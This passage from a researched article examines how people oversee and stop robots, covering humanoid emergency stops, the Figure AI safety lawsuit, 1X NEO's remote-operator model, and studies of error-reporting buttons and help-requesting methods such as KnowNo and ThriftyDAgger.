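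In a restaurant with a level floor, wheels are therefore the better choice for stopping. Legs make more sense where there are stairs, as in many homes, but homes are also where a robot is most likely to fall near a child or someone who can't move out of the way.

### What the person at the button needs to know

A person can notice a problem, judge it correctly, reach the stop button and press it, and a walking robot can still fall on someone. Counting correct presses would therefore make the robot look safer than it is.

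Users also cannot tell from the button what will happen when they press it. An X2 collapses after an emergency stop, while the G1 in the Siemens cell stays standing. A waiter who learned on one would expect the wrong thing from the other. If an employer or maker has time to teach an untrained person only one fact about the stop, it should probably be whether the robot falls or stays standing.

If the robot falls, everyone nearby needs to be out of range, preferably before anyone presses the button. AgiBot requires a metre of clear space around a performing X2, but the robot is 1.31 m tall, so it would reach beyond that space if it toppled stiffly, though it may stay within it if it crumpled. People also need to know not to catch the robot, although grabbing a falling object is close to a reflex. Someone in bed or in a wheelchair may be unable to get clear, and may also be the only person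 in the room who can press the button.

People still shouldn't hesitate to press stop when a robot is hurting someone, because a fall that might cause an injury is usually better than an injury already under way. But that comparison is hard to make in a second or two, and it is unreasonable to expect it from a person who doesn't know that the robot might fall.

If the robot stays standing, people may wrongly assume it is off. Factory workers expect to be able to approach a machine after an emergency stop. But a humanoid that remains standing after one is still running its motors and software, and a person who kneels beside it to pick up broken glass is relying on both to keep it from falling. Someone has to get it to sit or lie down, or support it, before the power can safely go off.

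The robot in Beijing, however, was already on the floor and could not fall any further, so cutting its power would have been the right way to stop it, and a command to stand still would have been useless. A maker could provide two controls, as the makers of the NimbRo telepresence robot did, but an untrained user would then have to choose between them under pressure. It would be better for the robot to choose the right kind of stop based on its posture, with a simple power cut as a backup in case the software has failed.

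### The Figure AI lawsuit

Employees who work around humanoids during development face these risks before any customer does. Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims it fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). A Figure AI spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims are "falsehoods" it will discredit in court.

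Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* reports that Gruendel pressed for an emergency stop button to protect employees who had to be near the robots. He alleges in the complaint that the company cooperated at first and then largely abandoned the work. According to a law firm's summary, DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), he also recommended keeping a certified emergency stop and, shortly before his dismissal on 2 September 2025, warned in writing about the end of safety certification efforts. Neither account explains whether the stop would have cut the power or kept the robot standing.

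Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch gash in the steel door. He says that in an impact test, a robot hit with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult skull. If his account is accurate, an emergency stop would not have been enough, because a single punch is over before anyone can reach a button. Keeping people further away would have helped more, and according to Gizmodo, Gruendel says he asked the chief engineer for that.

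Gruendel's complaint also alleges that in early 2025 the chief executive, Brett Adcock, asked what it would take to put Figure's robots in homes, then skipped the meeting about the resulting safety plan and ignored a shorter version.

Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial. No ruling or settlement appears to have been made public by early December 2026, so Gruendel's claims remain allegations.

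## A home robot with a remote expert: 1X NEO

1X, an American company with Norwegian roots, makes NEO, a humanoid robot for private homes. It is 168 cm tall, weighs 30 kg and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. *1X NEO Home Robot Order Today* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) promised early buyers a robot that could do basic tasks by itself, such as fetching things and opening the door to guests. If NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can book a 1X employee, called a "1X Expert", to guide it remotely.

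The restaurant staff in Cupertino were standing next to their robot but had no control they could use. An Expert has the controls and knows how to use them, but sees the room only through the robot and connects only by appointment.

### What 1X has delivered

1X (2026) announced in April that it had sold out its first year of production, over 10,000 robots, within five days of the launch. "Sold" overstates this, because under 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) a $200 deposit buys only a place on a waiting list with no promised date. Customers can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to order. The robot costs $20,000, or $499 a month.

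In the same announcement, 1X said its new factory in Hayward, California, was sending robots to the company's research lab and to "Internal Home Testing". The company planned to ship the first customer orders later in 2026. The Czech article *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, published by SMARTmania, reports that employees had priority for the first robots and that some American customers should get theirs before the end of the year. According to the article, customers in other countries have to wait until at least 2027.

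The Russian magazine Компьютерра announced in the title of *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) that humanoids have finally reached people's flats, but its summary mentions only that NEO is on sale. 1X was still taking deposits on its product page, *NEO*, in November. As of early December 2026, the company does not appear to have announced a delivery to a paying customer. Public information about Expert Mode therefore consists mostly of 1X's promises and a few demonstrations.

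### How 1X divides the work

NEO is supposed to work autonomously by default, and 1X says that safety-critical functions run on the robot's own computer. The owner sets chores by voice or in a phone app, marks areas the robot may not enter, and decides when an Expert may connect. The Expert wears a virtual reality (VR) headset and, according to Gizmodo, is a 1X employee in the United States. Owners can also steer NEO from anywhere with the app and a VR headset.

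1X rules out some tasks altogether. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot 'NEO' Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that cooking is unavailable at first and that the chief executive, Bernt Børnich, has said NEO can't pick up hot, sharp or overly heavy things. 1X's *Neo Cooking with Nick* explains that the company wants the robot to gain experience with safer tasks first. Blocking a task is a strong safeguard because it doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. But these restrictions may not last long, since 1X has already demonstrated NEO ironing a shirt.

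This arrangement does not assign anyone to watch NEO while it works alone. 1X advertises that owners can leave a list of chores and come back to a cleaner home, so for much of the day the robot may have no overseer, or only a bystander such as a visiting grandparent. The company has not said publicly whether its staff monitor robots outside booked sessions.

### One session from request to end

Suppose an owner books an Expert to do the laundry at 2 p.m., while the owner is at work and a grandparent is at home.

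| Stage | Who can see a hazard | Who can stop the robot | If the link drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner books the session | The grandparent, and the robot's own sensors | Owner, in the app | No Expert is connected yet; effect on the owner's app not published |
| Owner lets the Expert in | The same, then the Expert | Owner, by refusing the session | The session presumably can't start |
| Expert does the laundry | Expert, through the robot; the grandparent | Expert, or owner in the app | Not published |
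| Expert disconnects | The grandparent, and the robot's own sensors | Owner, in the app | Effect on the owner's app not published |

The owner gives the Expert access with a spoken command or on the phone. The rings of light where the robot's ears would be then change colour, to light blue according to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*. People in the room can then see that a human is steering, although the grandparent will understand this only if someone has explained the colour. People watching the video of the kicking robot in Saratov had no way to tell whether a human was steering it.

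The Expert hears the room and sees it through two wide-angle cameras at about adult eye height. Unlike the coffee robot's customers, who looked at their phones, an Expert has nothing else to do. But cameras in the head probably miss a toddler standing behind the robot's legs. 1X also promises to blur people in the picture, which may keep the Expert from seeing that someone is frightened or hasn't noticed the robot.

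BGR reports that the owner can end scheduled tasks in the app at any time. In this example the owner is at work and can't see the grandparent, except perhaps through the robot. The grandparent can see the problem but may not have the app. The specifications on the product page list no emergency stop button. NEO responds to speech, so shouting "stop" might work, but 1X has not published whether NEO obeys that command from anyone or whether it overrides an Expert. 1X also hasn't published what happens to NEO's balance, or to the basket in its hands, when someone ends a task mid-step.

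Remote control delays NEO's response because the picture must travel to the Expert and the command must travel back. 1X has not published how long this takes. NEO walks at 1.4 m/s, so each tenth of a second of delay adds 14 cm to the distance it covers before it begins to respond.

If the connection fails completely, the Expert can no longer intervene. A robot that runs its safety functions on board could still come to a controlled stop, as the humanoid in the Siemens cell did. But SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real* mentions a Tesla robot that collapsed on camera after its operator apparently disconnected. 1X has not said whether NEO would stand still, sit down or carry on alone.

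When the session ends, NEO goes back to working by itself. 1X has not published what the Expert has to check before leaving, such as whether a wet towel is still on the floor where the grandparent walks.

### What the body does when nobody reacts

The product page gives NEO's top hand speed as 8 m/s, fast enough to cross a metre in an eighth of a second. No owner or Expert could stop a blow at that speed, so the robot's construction has to limit the harm. NEO normally moves slowly, and 1X doesn't state whether its software limits the hands to a lower speed in homes.

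The padding under NEO's suit is a springy polymer lattice. It makes a collision last longer, which lowers the force at any one moment. 1X expresses the result as a head injury criterion (HIC) below 250. Crash-test engineers calculate this figure from the acceleration of the head during an impact:

HIC = the highest value of T × (average acceleration over T)^2.5

T is the length in seconds of a short part of the impact, and the acceleration is in multiples of gravity. US crash rules allow a HIC of up to 700 for a dummy the size of an average man.

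Softness can greatly reduce the HIC because it makes a blow last longer. If a blow changes the head's speed by a fixed amount at a steady rate, doubling its duration halves the acceleration and reduces the HIC to 2 × 0.5^2.5, or about 35% of what it was.

NEO's motors move its arms by pulling on tendons, and 1X describes the drives as having low inertia and being easy to push back. A person trapped against a wall could therefore probably push the arm away without finding a button first. This would be harder with a conventional robot arm, because its gears multiply the inertia of the spinning motor by the square of the gear ratio. At a ratio of 100, the motor resists a push 10,000 times as strongly as it would without gears, and the arm hits as if it were much heavier than it looks. NEO's covered joints also keep fingers from getting pinched.

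These protections work immediately, without anyone having to notice a problem, so they are more dependable than a stop control for someone who is asleep or can't move. But 1X doesn't give the test conditions, which affect the HIC figure: whether the test used a hand or the whole robot, how fast it was moving, whether the head was an adult's or a child's, and whether the head was free to move or against a wall. HIC also measures only blows to the head, so it doesn't cover a cut, a squeezed chest or a broken hip after a push.

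A fall is harder to make safe than a collision at walking speed. NEO carries about 30 joules when it walks into someone at normal speed, but would release about 150 joules if its centre of mass dropped by half a metre. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2026) notes that NEO sometimes falls over. The robot can also carry 25 kg, and its padding doesn't soften the impact of anything it drops.

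### How much help a home robot needs

In 2025 Joanna Stern, then at the *Wall Street Journal*, tried NEO at 1X's headquarters. According to SMARTmania, the robot took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing the dishwasher. An employee wearing a headset controlled all these movements, so the demonstration shows only what NEO could do at the time with a remote expert operating it.

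The best evidence on autonomous housework comes from Figure, a competitor whose former head of product safety is suing it. On 17 September 2026, Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, the neural network that controls its humanoid. It rented 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area and had the robot tidy the living room, fold towels and make the bed. The robot had practised these tasks elsewhere, but had never been in those homes or handled those objects.

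To pass Figure's tidying test, the robot had to put away all of the 13 to 15 toys, and a trial failed if a person stepped in even once for safety, according to 华尔街见闻's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*. The robot completed 237 of 420 attempts, or 56%, as Леви reports in *Подход Figure строится на предварительном обучении*. A version without pretraining on Figure's large collection of videos of human behavior completed 8.3%, or 9% according to other reports.

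Two months later, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) reported a much higher success rate, 96%, in a proof of concept where a humanoid running Google DeepMind's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines. Production lines present similar parts in similar places all day, whereas beds vary from one bedroom to the next, so the higher rate doesn't show that DeepMind's robot is far better.

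The size of the task matters as well. A robot that picks up each toy with 96% reliability and gets no second chance will clear a floor of 14 toys only about 56% of the time (0.96^14 ≈ 0.56). The match with Figure's result is a coincidence, and Figure's robot can recover from some mistakes. But the calculation shows that a robot can be good at single movements and still fail at nearly half of its chores.

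Success also varies widely between tasks for the same robot. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* lists results for an earlier DeepMind model, which succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36% of attempts to screw one in. Its success rate was 44% for tying a bin bag and 32% for a task with a dustpan.

At a 56% success rate, a robot that does ten chores a day would fail at 4.4 of them on average, or about 31 a week. If the failures were independent, the household would have a day without a failure about once every 11 months. At 96%, the robot would fail once every two or three days on average.

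These are task failures, and many would be trivial, such as a toy left under the sofa. Figure puts such failures in the same category as trials in which someone had to step in for safety, so the 56% does not measure how often the robot endangered anyone. It does suggest that the owner or an Expert would have a lot of work to do.

### How many robots one Expert can look after

An Expert who controls every movement can look after only one robot. If robots can work alone between interventions, one person can look after several. Robotics researchers call the number of robots per operator the fan-out:

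robots per operator = (time a robot can be left alone ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

After helping one robot, the operator has time to help others until the first one needs help again. The division gives the number of other robots, and the "+ 1" adds the first.

Suppose each chore takes 15 minutes and an Expert needs 10 minutes to fix a failure. A robot with a 56% success rate fails once every 2.3 chores, or about every 34 minutes. The fan-out is 34 ÷ 10 + 1 = 4.4, so one Expert could look after four robots. At a 96% success rate, failures would be 375 minutes apart and one Expert could look after 38 robots. If the Expert also needed five minutes to get oriented in an unfamiliar house, they could look after only three robots at the 56% success rate.

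The formula gives an upper limit because it assumes that robots never need help at the same time. When two do, one has to wait. A robot stuck handling a towel can wait ten minutes, but one leaning on a person can't, so fan-out is a reasonable way to plan for task failures but not for physical hazards. The formula also assumes that a robot can detect when to request help.

If 10,000 of 1X's robots each did ten chores a day at Figure's success rate, they would need about 7,300 hours of help daily, or more than 900 Experts working eight-hour shifts without breaks. 1X wants to be able to build over 100,000 robots a year by the end of 2027. It has not published how many Experts it employs or how many sessions the price includes.

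### The case for remote help, and its costs

The first argument for Expert Mode is competence, since an Expert has practised with the robot. But Stern's demonstration suggests that training has limits. Road to VR points out that an operator who gets no sense of touch from the headset has to rely on sight, and compares this to pouring wine with numb hands. A better headset might help with that, but the operator would still be far from the robot.

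The company also argues that the robot learns from each session, so it will need less help over time. Børnich calls this a social contract with early buyers: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." 1X introduced a model in January 2026 that is meant to take over some of the Experts' work. It generates a short video of how a task should look and turns that into movements. The model took 12 seconds to plan five seconds of movement, according to SMARTmania, and had trouble with pouring. The model is progress, but it is too early to tell how fast the need for Experts will shrink.

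The Robot Report suggests selling remote work as the product instead, with people cleaning homes and hotels from miles away. This would make clear who is in charge of the robot, but it would also let a stranger watch through its cameras whenever it works.

Loss of privacy is the most obvious drawback of either plan. 1X says owners can choose when Experts connect and where the robot may go, and can refuse to let the company use their data for training. SMARTmania notes that blurring hides faces but not the letters on the table. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025) quotes Kathleen McGee, a privacy lawyer, who warns that it is practically impossible to remove someone's data completely from a model already trained on it. She adds that courts and police may be able to demand recordings that owners think of as private.

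An earlier leak shows that controlling who connects to the robot isn't enough. In 2020, development versions of a Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had agreed to it. Contract workers in Venezuela, hired to label objects in the pictures, shared some of them in private social media groups, including one of a woman on the toilet. Nobody had been steering the vacuum cleaners. NEO's stored recordings carry a comparable risk, and employing Experts in the United States does little to reduce it. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) covers the company's website and its dealings with customers, but doesn't mention the robot's cameras or Expert sessions. Visitors and children also don't have an app that would let them refuse.

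Privacy protections can also make oversight worse. Blurring removes detail about the people the robot might hurt. Booking sessions in advance keeps strangers out of the home at other times, but it also means no Expert is there if something goes wrong then. No-go zones have less of a downside if, as SMARTmania describes, they keep the robot out of the room altogether. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes them as a limit on remote operators, in which case NEO could be alone in the bathroom with someone while the only trained person cannot look.

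Owners also come to depend on the company's staff. A robot that needs an Expert for laundry can't do it if 1X cuts the service, raises its price or has no Expert available. Owners can control the robot remotely themselves, but they would be doing so untrained, with the same narrow view and delay as the Expert. 1X has not published any training that owners must complete before remotely steering a 30 kg robot around their family.

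## A waiter robot with one button for reporting a mistake

1X plans to have a trained employee take over when its robot can't manage a chore. Researchers at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan tried the much cheaper approach of giving customers a button for reporting mistakes. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success*, Terashima, Yano and colleagues (2026) had a robot take and serve orders in a mock restaurant, for one group of visitors without the button and another with it. The robot completed 55% of its tasks without the button and 86% with it. The button accounts for only about half of that rise, but the experiment also shows how often untrained people corrected a robot that was getting something wrong.

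### How one press corrects an order

The robot was Toyota's Human Support Robot, which has wheels, an arm, a microphone and a display. It has a fixed list of skills, such as moving to a place or grasping an object. GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, receives this list with the customer's order and picks one skill and a target for it. After the robot carries out that skill, the model picks the next one based on what the robot has already done. This repeats until the model outputs "Done". The method follows an earlier system, SayCan, which according to Terashima and colleagues succeeded at 87% of tasks that needed one action but at fewer than half of those that needed several.

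Suppose a customer orders green tea. The robot drives to the drinks, mistakes a bottle of cola for the tea, grasps it and sets off for the table. The robot has no record of an error, because it classified the bottle as tea. Some robots, such as one called KnowNo, ask for help when they are uncertain, but that doesn't catch a mistake the robot is confident about. The customer can see the cola and presses the button on a tablet to report the mistake.

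Pressing the button signals to the language model only that something has failed. The model also gets the order and a list of the skills the robot has carried out so far, and from these it has to infer what went wrong and how to fix it. Here the robot's last step was to grasp a drink, so the most likely mistake is that it picked up the wrong one, and the robot goes back for the tea.

A misheard order is harder to diagnose. If the speech recognition wrongly recorded "cola", the model is working from the wrong order, so fetching a different bottle of cola would not help. The robot has to check the order with the customer.

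A spoken correction such as "that's cola, I asked for tea" would give the robot far more information than a button press. But speech recognition errors were one of the main reasons the robot failed, so it could mishear the correction too. Customers can also press the button without knowing what the robot can do or what it got wrong.

### Where the extra successes came from

| | Without the button | With the button |
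|---|---|---|
| Users | 91 | 133 |
| Tasks | 38 | 50 |
| Succeeded without help | 21 (55%) | 35 (70%) |
| Recovered through the button | – | 8 |
| Failed | 17 | 7 |
| Total successes | 21 (55%) | 43 (86%) |

If nobody had pressed the button, the second group would still have reached 70%. The button added 16 percentage points, and the other 15 came from something else. Those 15 points may have been luck, since two groups of this size would differ by at least that much about 15% of the time even if the robot worked equally well for both. The second group, made up of different people, may also have spoken more clearly or ordered in a quieter room.

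The button would have helped the first group more, because the robot made more mistakes there for people to correct:

final success rate = s + (1 − s) × p × r

Here s is the share of tasks that succeed without help, p is the share of failures for which someone presses the button, and r is the share of presses that lead to a recovery. For the second group, this gives 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.53 × 1 = 0.86, so the button could raise the success rate from 70% to 86%. If the first group had had the button and used it as often, its success rate would have risen from 55% to about 79%.

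Terashima and colleagues counted eight button presses, and the robot recovered after each one, so r was 100%. The sample is small, and a system that repaired only 70% of reported failures would still repair all eight about 6% of the time. Nobody seems to have pressed the button when the robot was working correctly, unlike the novices who redirected the tunnel robot too early.

They also point out that over 90% of users never pressed the button, but most of those users had no failure to report. A more useful figure is the share of failures that users rescued, which was 8 of 15 (53%). With so few failures, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 75%.

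If all eight presses led to recoveries, nobody pressed the button during the other seven failures. Users therefore appear to have either missed the mistake or noticed it and not pressed. This is an inference, because the paper doesn't describe each of the seven failures. But its observations support this: some users did not notice that the robot had failed, and others, especially primary school children, tended not to press even when the robot had failed. A newer language model would not have helped with either problem.

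### Why lower anxiety need not mean better oversight

In each condition, 36 people filled in a questionnaire with a five-point scale. The average score for feeling anxious about the robot's behavior was 3.1 without the button and 2.2 with it. The score for finding its behavior unexpected was 3.0 without the button and 2.5 with it.

Because so few people used the button, Terashima and colleagues suggest that merely having a way to correct the robot made people less anxious. That is plausible, but the second group also saw a robot that got more orders right, which could have reassured them by itself. Giving a third group a button that did nothing would help separate the two explanations.

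Even if the button calmed people, they may not have overseen the robot any better. Someone who hasn't noticed the cola has no reason to be anxious, and feeling reassured by the button may lead people to watch the robot less. The first group strongly agreed (4.5 out of 5) that they had wanted to give the robot more instructions or point out its failures. Yet when the second group could do so, they left nearly half the failures unreported.

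People's trust in a robot can stay steady because they have missed its mistakes, as a laboratory experiment in Berlin shows. In *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* (2025), 42 people predicted which of six coloured squares a robot arm would move to, then did a timed memory task. For 28 of them, a display on the robot showed eyes or arrows that pointed to the target, but in a few trials pointed to the wrong square. Only 9 noticed. The group's trust did not fall after the errors, and the paper's explanation is that people don't lose trust over an error they haven't seen. A restaurant that surveyed its customers could find that they trusted the robot without learning whether it was reliable or they had overlooked its mistakes.

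### What helps people notice

Naendrup-Poell and Onnasch (2026), in *Predictive robot eyes shape visual attention, performance, and trust*, describe two follow-up studies with the same robot. This time they told and showed participants that the eyes or arrows indicated where the arm would go next, and they made these cues easier to read. In both studies, a misleading cue now made people slower to look at the correct square and to predict it, which suggests that they were using the cues. Trust mostly fell after the errors and recovered later, as one would expect if people had noticed them.

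Because several things changed at once, the difference from the first experiment can't be credited to the explanation alone. But all the changes were easy to make, and a waiter robot could copy them by showing a picture of the drink it is about to fetch and asking the customer to check it. Terashima and colleagues also want the robot to show clearly what it is doing, so that people can judge it at a glance instead of watching it constantly.

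Some errors are harder to notice than others. In one of the four tunnels, the simulated robot chose a long passage it had already explored instead of stalling, and Jiang and colleagues report that only a few of their 27 participants recognised and corrected this. A wrong drink is also hard to notice, since from across the room the robot looks the same as it would carrying the right one.

People also seem more likely to respond to a robot's mistake when they are in a group. When the coffee robot made an error in front of a group, every member reacted visibly, but some people who were alone did not. Stiber and colleagues found that groups said something informative, such as what had caused the error, for 96% of the errors, while people on their own did so for 15%. In the Kyushu experiment, tasks had an average of 2.7 users, who were watching closely because they were at an event. A diner eating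 alone and looking at a phone would probably rescue fewer than 8 failures in 15.

### Seeing a mistake and leaving it alone

People don't always act on what they notice. In *Helping or watching it happen* (Stedtler, Harrison and Fantasia, 2026), 17 people played noughts and crosses against a humanoid robot called Epi, which marked its squares with balls. The robot sometimes failed to pick up a ball and moved its empty hand to the board anyway. One player reached out to help but stopped with her hand in the air. When it happened again, she asked the researcher, "should I help him?" Another player carried on as if the ball were there and placed her own ball to block the robot's imaginary move.

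This study was small and qualitative, and participants could ask the researcher in the room for permission. But a customer in a restaurant may be just as unsure whether correcting the robot is their job, and a button for reporting mistakes at least makes it clear that they are allowed to correct it.

The button doesn't remove every reason to stay silent. Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2025), in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions*, had 28 people, most with little experience of robots, work with a robot arm that made planned mistakes. One participant felt uncomfortable telling the robot that it had done something wrong. Another hadn't intended to report a mistake because they weren't sure the robot could fix it. Pressing a button may feel less like criticism than reporting a mistake out loud, and a customer who has seen the robot correct one mistake has more reason to report the next.

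The primary school children in Kyushu may have had a different difficulty. They gave the robot 3.5 out of 5 for how easily they could understand its next action, while adults gave it 4.1. Terashima and colleagues think younger users therefore struggled to tell when to step in. Children could use the simple button, but they still had to decide whether the robot was making a mistake or about to do something else.

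### Button, voice, gesture or app

Half the participants in the study by Stiber, Taylor and Huang could report errors only by speaking, in whatever words they liked. They built a bench with the robot's help, then told it how to sort objects into boxes. The researchers measured the time from each error to the start of the report.

*OpenZilo* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared speech with hand gestures, using a ring that contains microphones and a motion sensor. Ten people steered a slow robot and, on a cue, stopped it either by saying a command in Mandarin or by briefly moving the ring upwards. Here, the measured time ran from the cue until the robot stood still.

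| Control | Situation | Typical time | Errors reported or robots stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken report | Building a bench | 11.22 s (average) | All the errors people noticed |
| Spoken report | Sorting objects | 6.74 s (average) | 91.7% of the errors people noticed |
| Spoken stop | On a cue | 2.18 s (median) | 47 of 50 |
| Gesture stop | On a cue | 1.24 s (median) | 48 of 50 |
| Tablet button | Being served | Not reported | 8 of 15 |

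The tablet's result looks the worst, but it is the only one that includes mistakes nobody noticed. Stiber, Taylor and Huang excluded anyone who saw no errors, and *OpenZilo* told people when to stop the robot.

Someone who already knows it is time to speak can stop a robot by voice in about two seconds. People must therefore have spent most of the seven to eleven seconds before a spoken report noticing the error and deciding to mention it, although the robots and tasks differed too much for an exact subtraction. People may have been quicker at sorting because they only had to watch the robot, while the bench task kept them busy. When the robot also watched their faces, listened for reactions and asked whether everything was going to plan, errors were identified about two seconds sooner in both tasks.

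Stopping the robot with a gesture was about 0.9 seconds faster than with speech. That difference hardly matters when the robot is bringing the wrong drink, but it is nearly half of the two seconds that a person one metre from a moving robot arm might have. Much of the delay with speech came after the person finished talking, when the robot took a median of 1.32 seconds to stop, against 0.49 seconds after a gesture. Spoken commands failed 3 times out of 50 and gestures 2 times out of 50, so neither method is reliable enough to be the only emergency stop. The *OpenZilo* paper doesn't measure how often an ordinary hand movement would stop the robot by accident.

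There is less evidence on physical buttons. In a remote driving simulation, *Design, Implementation and Evaluation of an Immersive Teleoperation Interface* recorded two emergency takeovers with a physical button and six with a gesture. All eight happened within about two seconds, but the system logged times only to the nearest second, so the results don't show whether the button or the gesture was faster.

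In *CALM* (Gao, Zhu and Zhuang, 2026), each of 41 seated people used a mouse button to stop a humanoid walking towards them at 0.4 m/s when it came uncomfortably close. The experiment therefore measured discomfort, not whether people could spot an error. People stopped the robot 31 to 36 cm farther away when it held its arms straight out than when its arms were down. But its outstretched hands reached 45 cm in front of its body, so the nearest part of the robot ended up about 10 cm closer to them. People did not fully allow for the robot's reach, even though stopping it was their only task.

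None of these experiments timed a phone app. The tablet in Kyushu also had a touchscreen, but its users didn't have to look for the right control, unlike the employee in Cupertino, who apparently had to do so while holding on to a robot. A waiter robot could combine the button with speech by pausing its task when someone presses it, then asking what is wrong. That would keep the first step simple and give the language model more information.

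### A wrong drink can wait

The failures in Kyushu were incorrect orders that put nobody in danger, so the figure of 8 in 15 can't be used directly to estimate the risk of collisions. A robot's arm is harder to overlook than the wrong bottle, but the customer has more time to notice the bottle because the robot has to carry it to the table.

The button is also unsuitable for use in a collision. One of the paper's illustrations labels it "stop", but Terashima and colleagues describe it as a way to request a new plan. They don't report how long the model takes to produce one or how quickly the arm stops moving. A parent who pressed "stop" because the arm was pushing against a child would need the arm to stop before the model started on a new plan. A restaurant using this system would therefore need a separate emergency stop and a different label for the button that corrects orders.

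## Robots that decide when to ask for help

Customers in the Kyushu experiment left 7 of the robot's 15 failures unreported. A robot can instead monitor itself and ask a person for help when it is likely to go wrong. The person no longer has to watch for trouble, but still has to judge what is wrong, reach the control and act.

A robot that asks about everything saves no work, so each method needs a rule for when to ask. KnowNo (2023) limits how often the robot may be wrong and lets it ask as many questions as that requires, while ThriftyDAgger (2021) limits how often the robot may interrupt, even if some failures remain. Most newer failure detectors use conformal prediction, the statistical technique behind KnowNo, to decide when to raise an alarm.

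### KnowNo: asking when more than one option is left

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) starts with a robot that gets its next step from a language model. Someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but there are two on the counter, one plastic and one metal. If the robot picks the metal bowl without asking, it could damage the microwave or start a fire.

KnowNo first has the language model write four different next steps, then adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct, and the program reads the probability the model gives to each option's letter. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences works less well, because a sentence's length affects its probability.

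The model can give a high probability to a wrong answer, so the next stage, calibration, measures how far to trust these numbers. The researchers collected 400 example situations and marked the correct option in each. Every example then gets a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct option

A low score means the model favoured the right answer. The program sorts the 400 scores from lowest to highest. If the robot is allowed to be wrong at most 15% of the time, the program picks the score at position (400 + 1) × (1 − 0.15) = 340.85, rounded up to 341. This score is the conformal quantile, q.

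In a new situation, the robot forms a prediction set of all options whose probability is at least 1 − q. If the set contains exactly one option, the robot acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

If q is 0.7, the cut-off is 0.3. When the options have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35, 0.15 and 0.05, the first two remain and the robot asks which one the person meant. When the probabilities are 0.80, 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03, only the first remains and the robot goes ahead.

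The method works because, if the new situation comes from the same mix as the 400 examples, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 possible positions among theirs. The score is therefore at or below the 341st-lowest example score at least 341 times in 401, or 85% of the time, and whenever it is, the prediction set contains the correct option.

This argument does not require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but a robot with a worse model has to ask the user more questions. Ren and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour the letters D and E whatever they stood for. It still met the target for correct plans, but it would have had to ask for help in 86% of tasks, compared with 67% for the Google model they mainly used.

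An unlucky set of examples could still make the cut-off too lenient, so Ren and colleagues calibrate to a lower error rate than they promise. With 400 examples, they must aim for about 11% to be 99% sure of staying within 15%.

### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan. It assumes that the robot has identified the objects correctly, that it can carry out the plan, and that the person answers correctly. During tests in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan in 87% of tasks but completed only 76%, because its movements succeeded about 86% of the time. Without help, it would have chosen correctly in 62% of tasks.

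In another test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to the tastes of a simulated person. Being able to ask for help raised its completion rate from 38% to 74%, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

Real people sometimes give wrong answers. In the worst case, each wrong answer spoils a task that would otherwise have succeeded:

guaranteed success = 1 − allowed error − (share of tasks with a question × share of those answered wrongly)

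The more a robot asks for help, the more its success depends on the quality of the answers. With an allowed error of 15%, a robot is guaranteed to succeed in 85% of tasks if people always answer correctly. If it asks in 40% of tasks and people answer wrongly 10% of the time, guaranteed success falls to 81%. If it asks in 67% of tasks, as the kitchen robot did, it falls to about 78%. Ren and colleagues say future work could include human error in the calibration.

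Calibration also takes work. Labelling 400 examples took about an hour and a half for one-step tasks and four hours for longer ones. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect its examples from the person who uses it, but few owners will want to answer 400 questions before the robot does its first chore. The examples also go out of date, because after a household moves or has a baby, the robot will face situations unlike the ones it was calibrated on.

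### ThriftyDAgger: a budget for interruptions

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot that learns movements by copying a person. When the robot needs help, it asks the person to take over the controls, rather than pick from a list as KnowNo's user does. In the main simulated task, a robot arm picks up a ring and places it over a peg.

The robot asks for help for two reasons, one of which is novelty. The researchers train five neural networks on different random samples of the same demonstrations, and each network proposes the next movement. The proposals are mostly similar in familiar positions but diverge in unfamiliar ones, where the networks have few examples to copy. The program measures novelty as the variance between the proposals, averaged over the parts of the movement, such as height and rotation.

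The other reason is risk. Some moments are familiar but need precision, such as lowering the ring onto the peg. Another network learns from past attempts to estimate the probability that the robot will reach its goal if it makes the movement it is planning:

risk = 1 − estimated probability of reaching the goal

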